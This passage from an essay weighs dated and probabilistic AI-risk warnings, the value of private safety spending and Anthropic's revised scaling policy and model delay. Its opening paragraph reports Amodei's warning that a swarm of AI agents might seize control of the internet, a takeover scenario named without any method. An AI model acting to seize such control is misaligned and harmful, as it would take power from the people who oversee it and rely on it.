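Warnings that give a date also risk being proved wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famine on that scale did not come, and critics of environmental warnings still cite his prediction. Ortutay reports that in September 2026 Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet within a year, or perhaps six months. If nothing like that has happened by September 2027, many people will count it against him.

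Research on weather warnings suggests that false alarms do harm and that giving probabilities can help. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people deciding whether to treat icy roads trusted a forecast's advice more, and made better decisions, when it came with a probability. Someone who hears "a 10% chance by 2036" at least knows that nothing should happen nine times out of ten. This favours Hubinger's kind of warning over Coxon's, although road crews can learn what 10% means from hundreds of forecasts, and people can't learn this way from forecasts of extinction.

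### How much anyone can do alone

Private efforts don't have to achieve much to be worth their cost. Under Shulman and Thornley's harshest assumptions, $1 billion spent on AI safety pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 650,000. Coefficient Giving's grants could fail almost completely and still meet that threshold. If risk estimates have helped to direct even a small part of this money well, they have some value even if Congress never passes a law.

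But one in 650,000 is a very small part of a 10% risk, and much more money is going into AI development. Anthropic's share sale alone raised about 80 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in a year, and the company has $750 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Competition also limits what a company will do with its own models. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It will still delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic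 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciated the honesty but thought the company had basically given up on hard commitments.

The argument for staying in the race is convenient for Anthropic, which makes money by not pausing, but it has some merit. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% with every company in the race. If a careful company drops out, the risk might fall to 9.5% because there is less competition, or rise to 11% because careless companies now lead. Whether the company should drop out depends on which of these is right, and it can't work that out from the overall estimate of 10%.

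A six-week delay is a small test of whether others will follow. Amodei asked them to do so in an essay, and OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which suggests that a short delay need not frighten investors. A delay long enough to let a rival take the lead would be a much harder test. Amodei also called in his essay for compulsory testing and a power to block models whose safety has not kept up, so even the company that has slowed down doesn't think voluntary steps are enough.

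The best remaining argument for the adoption view is that, without a law, a risk estimate affects only the people who believe it and are willing to give something up. The least careful developer, which may pose most of the danger, is the least likely to do either.
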